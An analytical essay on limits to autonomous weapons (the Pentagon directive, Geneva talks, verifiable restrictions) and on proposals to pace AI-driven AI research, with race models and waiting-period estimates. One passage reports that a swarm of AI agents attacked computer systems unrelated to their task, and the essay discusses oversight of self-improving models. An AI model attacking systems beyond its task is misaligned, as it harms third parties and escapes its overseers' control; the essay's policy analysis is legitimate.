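In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses his own mistake to argue for human judgement. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers.

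The person in the loop had several sources of information and still got it wrong, much like the captain of the Vincennes. This could support automating the decision, and Ramos accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports. But he thinks that in close ground combat a machine should only inform the decision, because a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Telling these apart requires a judgement about intent, which he thinks more data will not supply.

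He also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. A drone cannot take responsibility, and if it attacks the wrong people, the developer, the manufacturer, the commander and the state can each blame another. Small Wars Journal adds that a drone with no data link may leave no video or operator's log, so investigators may struggle to find out what happened.

Ramos recognises that the argument about intent is weaker for other kinds of combat. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-ordered airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. An incoming missile has no civilian use, and it leaves the defender very little time. Speed is therefore needed most in some of the places where a machine's poor judgement does least harm, although friendly aircraft may be there too, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

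### What the American directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets the American rules. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz pointed out that this does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who decides where and when to launch an autonomous weapon may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

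The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A government that had fallen behind in speed could easily describe its need as urgent, so the review is most likely to be waived when the pressure to delegate is greatest.

In August 2026 Small Wars Journal still described the directive as the governing policy, but criticised it for leaving "appropriate" unclear, especially where jamming may cut the operator's link to the weapon. The journal recommended a memorandum on when forces may take people out of the loop. Just Security argued in July that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

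Meanwhile, the government is pushing for faster adoption. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). In early October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later Vincent reported that an internal memo had set deadlines for working out its details. Neither step repeals the directive.

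The Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress because it is the Pentagon's own policy. A law would be harder to undo. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved such rules, but a committee's approval does not make them law.

### What suppliers can refuse

Companies can also set limits by refusing to sell their products or by restricting how customers use them. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.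 OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

One supplier's refusal therefore causes a delay at most if a competitor will take the contract, much as when one exchange slows trading and its rivals do not. A limit shared by all the leading suppliers would be stronger, but it would still not cover most drones. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, often starting from free open-source software, and run them on cheap chips. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told NPR that his drones' AI is very different from the AI in the data centres that power Claude. A restriction on large models is more likely to affect intelligence analysis and the drafting of target lists.

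Limits on hardware have not worked well either. Russia put Nvidia minicomputers in its drones despite American export controls. China banned the sale of key drone parts to Ukraine, but Ukraine still built nearly two million drones in 2024. The parts are small, have many civilian uses and pass easily through intermediaries.

Software may be easier to protect than hardware. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that Ukraine encrypts its software to slow copying. Encryption preserves a lead, but it would also prevent an inspector from learning what a captured drone could attack, which Ukrainian experts were able to learn in Zaporizhzhia.

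### Two more years in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already bans blinding laser weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted them to start negotiating an agreement by the end of 2026.

Before that November's review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. According to the legal news site Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

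Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers such as the European Union, so the others carried on informally. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and voluntary parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding.

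Negotiators announced a compromise early on 21 November. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only after that whether it should be binding or voluntary. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the compromise as a softened agreement to extend the discussions. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

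The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. If 128 states each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, they would all accept it only 28 per cent of the time. The rule also weakens proposals before anyone blocks them. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries in favour of rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

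The American resistance in Geneva is hard to reconcile with official statements that the country would build autonomous weapons only if its competitors forced it to. This resistance suggests either that the United States wants an advantage, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or that it does not expect Russia and China to comply with a binding limit.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage sales and make their use less acceptable, but it would do little for a member facing a faster enemy that had not joined.

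### Which limits could be checked

The proposals for the new instrument mostly restrict what an autonomous weapon may attack, how much control a person must keep, or where and for how long the weapon may operate. The Red Cross has recommended a mixture of these since 2021, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They differ in how well outsiders could check them and in how far they would reduce the reward for speed:

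| Limit | What outsiders could check | Effect on the reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous attacks on people | Wreckage and victims after an attack, and software if they can read it | Removes it against soldiers on foot, but not against vehicles or missiles |
| A person must approve each target | Whether the weapon has a radio or cable link, but not whether anyone used it | Removes most of it if both sides comply |
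| Small area and short duration | Battery, fuel and range, but not limits set in software | Little |

A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would still allow automated missile defences, where machines are most useful, so states could accept it without giving up much protection. They could not easily prove compliance, because the same camera and computer can recognise a soldier or a tank. A drone with no antenna killing soldiers far from any vehicle would be evidence of a breach. One such death could be an accident, as the debris in Zaporizhzhia illustrates, but a long series would be hard to explain as accidents.

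Requiring a person's approval would reduce the reward for speed most, because both sides would have to wait for someone to decide. Software settings are hard to inspect, but if a treaty required every attack drone to carry a radio or a fibre-optic cable, investigators could identify at least the most blatant breaches from the wreckage. They could not tell whether the operator had looked at the target for twenty seconds or not at all. The rule would also be expensive under heavy jamming. If the hit rate fell from 75 per cent to 15, a side that complied would need five times as many drones, unless its targets were close enough to reach by cable.

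Limits on area and duration mainly reduce mistakes. Suppose there is one civilian lorry per square kilometre and a drone mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a military vehicle. A drone that searches one square kilometre per flight will then average one mistake every hundred flights, while one that searches a hundred square kilometres will average one mistake per flight. Such limits protect civilians, but they do not make a slow weapon more competitive with a fast one.

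Keeping the two sides' weapons farther apart, as in the earlier example of two navies, would reduce the advantage of speed. If attack drones fly at 200 kilometres an hour and both sides keep them 5 kilometres behind a ceasefire line, the first drones could cross it 90 seconds after launch. If both sides keep them 50 kilometres back, the defenders have 15 minutes, which is enough time for a person to check a warning. Small drones would be harder to monitor than ships because they are easy to hide in a van. This separation is practical only before a war or after a ceasefire, since armies already fighting will not move their drones out of range.

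## Automated AI research and proposals to slow it

Companies that build AI are also handing decisions to machines, and their AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its model Claude wrote much of that code. Anthropic adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

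Rivals in automated AI research are also racing for speed, but they are shortening the months between one model and the next rather than the microseconds before an order arrives. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path two months apart, and a certain model doubles the speed of research. The leader gets that model first and does four months' worth of work in the two months before the follower gets it. The follower then speeds up as well, so the lead is still two months, but the gap in what their models can do is twice as large.

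How much AI research can speed up depends on which parts of the work AI can shorten. If a new model takes six months and each one cuts the time to the next by a third, the intervals are 6, 4, 2.7 months and so on, and the endless series adds up to 18 months. If three of the six months are a training run that AI cannot shorten, the interval never falls below three months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks limited computing power could still set such a floor, although speed has already doubled without reaching it.

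### The evidence of acceleration

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict the next fragment of a text. Researchers test the model on text it has not seen and average −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of its models' loss, a measure of their error in predicting text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). With natural logarithms, those figures mean that the models typically gave the right fragment of text a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence*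 (2026) that publishing the record gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Their data cover 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

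Loss doesn't measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss also depends on how a developer divides text into fragments, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two broader capability indexes did not. METR has suggested that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use a long answer, but this is only a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

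The record does not establish that AI caused the change either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more mundane explanation that would account for the same kink in the curve. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and had spare computing power to use.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access. According to the summary of the findings in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks this already crosses Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".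 The company had told investors only that it might cross that threshold imminently.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still growing in November 2026, points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic simply adopted the same method late. The acceleration looks real, but how much of it comes from AI doing research is less certain, although the people with the best access think it is more than half.

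### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

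Suppose two teams can see each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower would rather win with any safety level above that, so it is willing to cut its own safety down to *s*(1 − *e*). The leader stays in front only if

*s* − *s*(1 − *e*) ≤ Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster. The risk rises to 80 per cent if the lead is only 0.2, and the leader itself builds the dangerous machine because a reckless rival is close behind.

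Solving the model for two teams under different assumptions about what they know gives these average risks:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rival's position. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and stronger teams cut theirs because they expect this. Without that knowledge, a weak team has no special reason to gamble. When teams also learn their rival's position, the danger rises slightly in the first row but falls in the second, so more openness does not always mean more danger. Adding teams can make the race much more dangerous. With five teams that know nothing, the 25 per cent in the first row rises to 70 per cent.

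In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later modeled races that the weaker side sometimes wins. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead settles the outcome. In their model, revealing capabilities leads rivals to take fewer risks if they learn that they are far apart in capability, and more if they learn that they are close.

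By this reasoning, OpenAI's decision to publish its loss record could be harmful if rivals learn from it that they are nearly level. But Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race that ends in disaster requires only that each side know whether its rival has stopped, which an inspector could report without revealing how far the rival has got. METR's redacted report is frustrating, but it may be closer to the right arrangement than full publication.

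### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

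Later that month, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

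In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next with no human involvement or understanding.

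Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

Pachocki instead proposes a shared limit on loss that laboratories would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but also described drawbacks of such a limit. Lorica highlights two of them: laboratories could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit ignores and which has its own alignment problems, or use the delay to find better ways to train.

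### How much time a wait would buy

A 60-day wait before using a new model delays research by less than 60 days, because the company keeps using its previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research twice as fast as people alone and the new one makes it three times as fast. During the wait, the company does 120 days' worth of work instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it does the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days. Each wait therefore delays research by 20 days, and six successive waits delay it by four months.

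Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar total from a far more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement. Anthropic's six-week delay, during which other research continued, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

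Both estimates come from the same model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But four months would have to be a large underestimate for the true figure to be the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

### Why a wait is not quite a batch auction

A waiting period, like a batch auction, makes a lead worth less. While progress is slower, a month's lead means a smaller gap in capability. Unlike traders in a batch auction, though, the laboratories share no deadline, because each one's waiting period starts when its own model is ready. If one finishes on 1 March and another on 1 April, a 60-day wait lets the first use its model on 30 April and the second on 31 May, still a month apart. In this respect the rule is more like an exchange delaying every order by the same amount.

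A regulator could come closer to a batch auction by setting four dates a year on which every laboratory may start using its newest model for research. A ten-day lead would then matter only about one time in nine, but a three-month lead would always matter. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Budish and colleagues could propose an interval a thousand times longer than a typical lead in trading, which for laboratories three months apart would be 250 years.

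Enforcement is a bigger difference. An exchange enforces its own delay, whereas a laboratory runs its models on computers it controls and could quietly put a new one to work early. Embedded evaluators would expose such cheating sooner, as the repeated delegation game requires. But they might still struggle to decide whether a model is "significantly" better than the last, and a company could release its improvements in steps too small to qualify. An American law would also bind only laboratories within its jurisdiction.

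### Capture, hypocrisy and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. The charge seems stronger against the plan's audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, than against its speed limit. The waiting period applies to models at the frontier, so a newcomer that is still catching up would mostly escape it. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm, which would be odd if he wanted the rules to protect his company.

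Others accuse Anthropic of racing while warning against it. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gathered signatures for a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". One reason was the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei answers with what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy good safety practices that attract staff and customers, and copy a leader most readily. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into both the race to the top and the race to develop AI, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Evidence about Anthropic's sincerity would not settle this disagreement, which is about how hard the safety problem is.

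Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks America has room to slow down a little if it keeps restricting technology exports to China. Lifland argues instead that the United States should pause now to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate, because making superintelligence safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American talk of a race could lead China to start racing, much as in the assurance game.

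### What a leader's support proves

A leading company has selfish reasons to support a rule that slows everyone equally, because the rule keeps it ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to think investors expected the plan to hurt the company.

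A company that was behind would also have a selfish reason to support a pause, since it would gain time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call. Since they were not all in the lead, their agreement makes a plot by the leader less likely. But it does not show that any of them would hold back alone, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that binds everyone.

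A company's voluntary sacrifices are more informative. Anthropic's six-week delay could have used up half of a three-month lead, but it also improved security, which the company wanted anyway. Its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei thinks everyone should observe. Anthropic may be willing to wait that long only if its rivals do, or it may want credit for restraint while giving up little. Its behavior so far fits both explanations. If a rival overtook Anthropic and Anthropic kept waiting, that would distinguish them.
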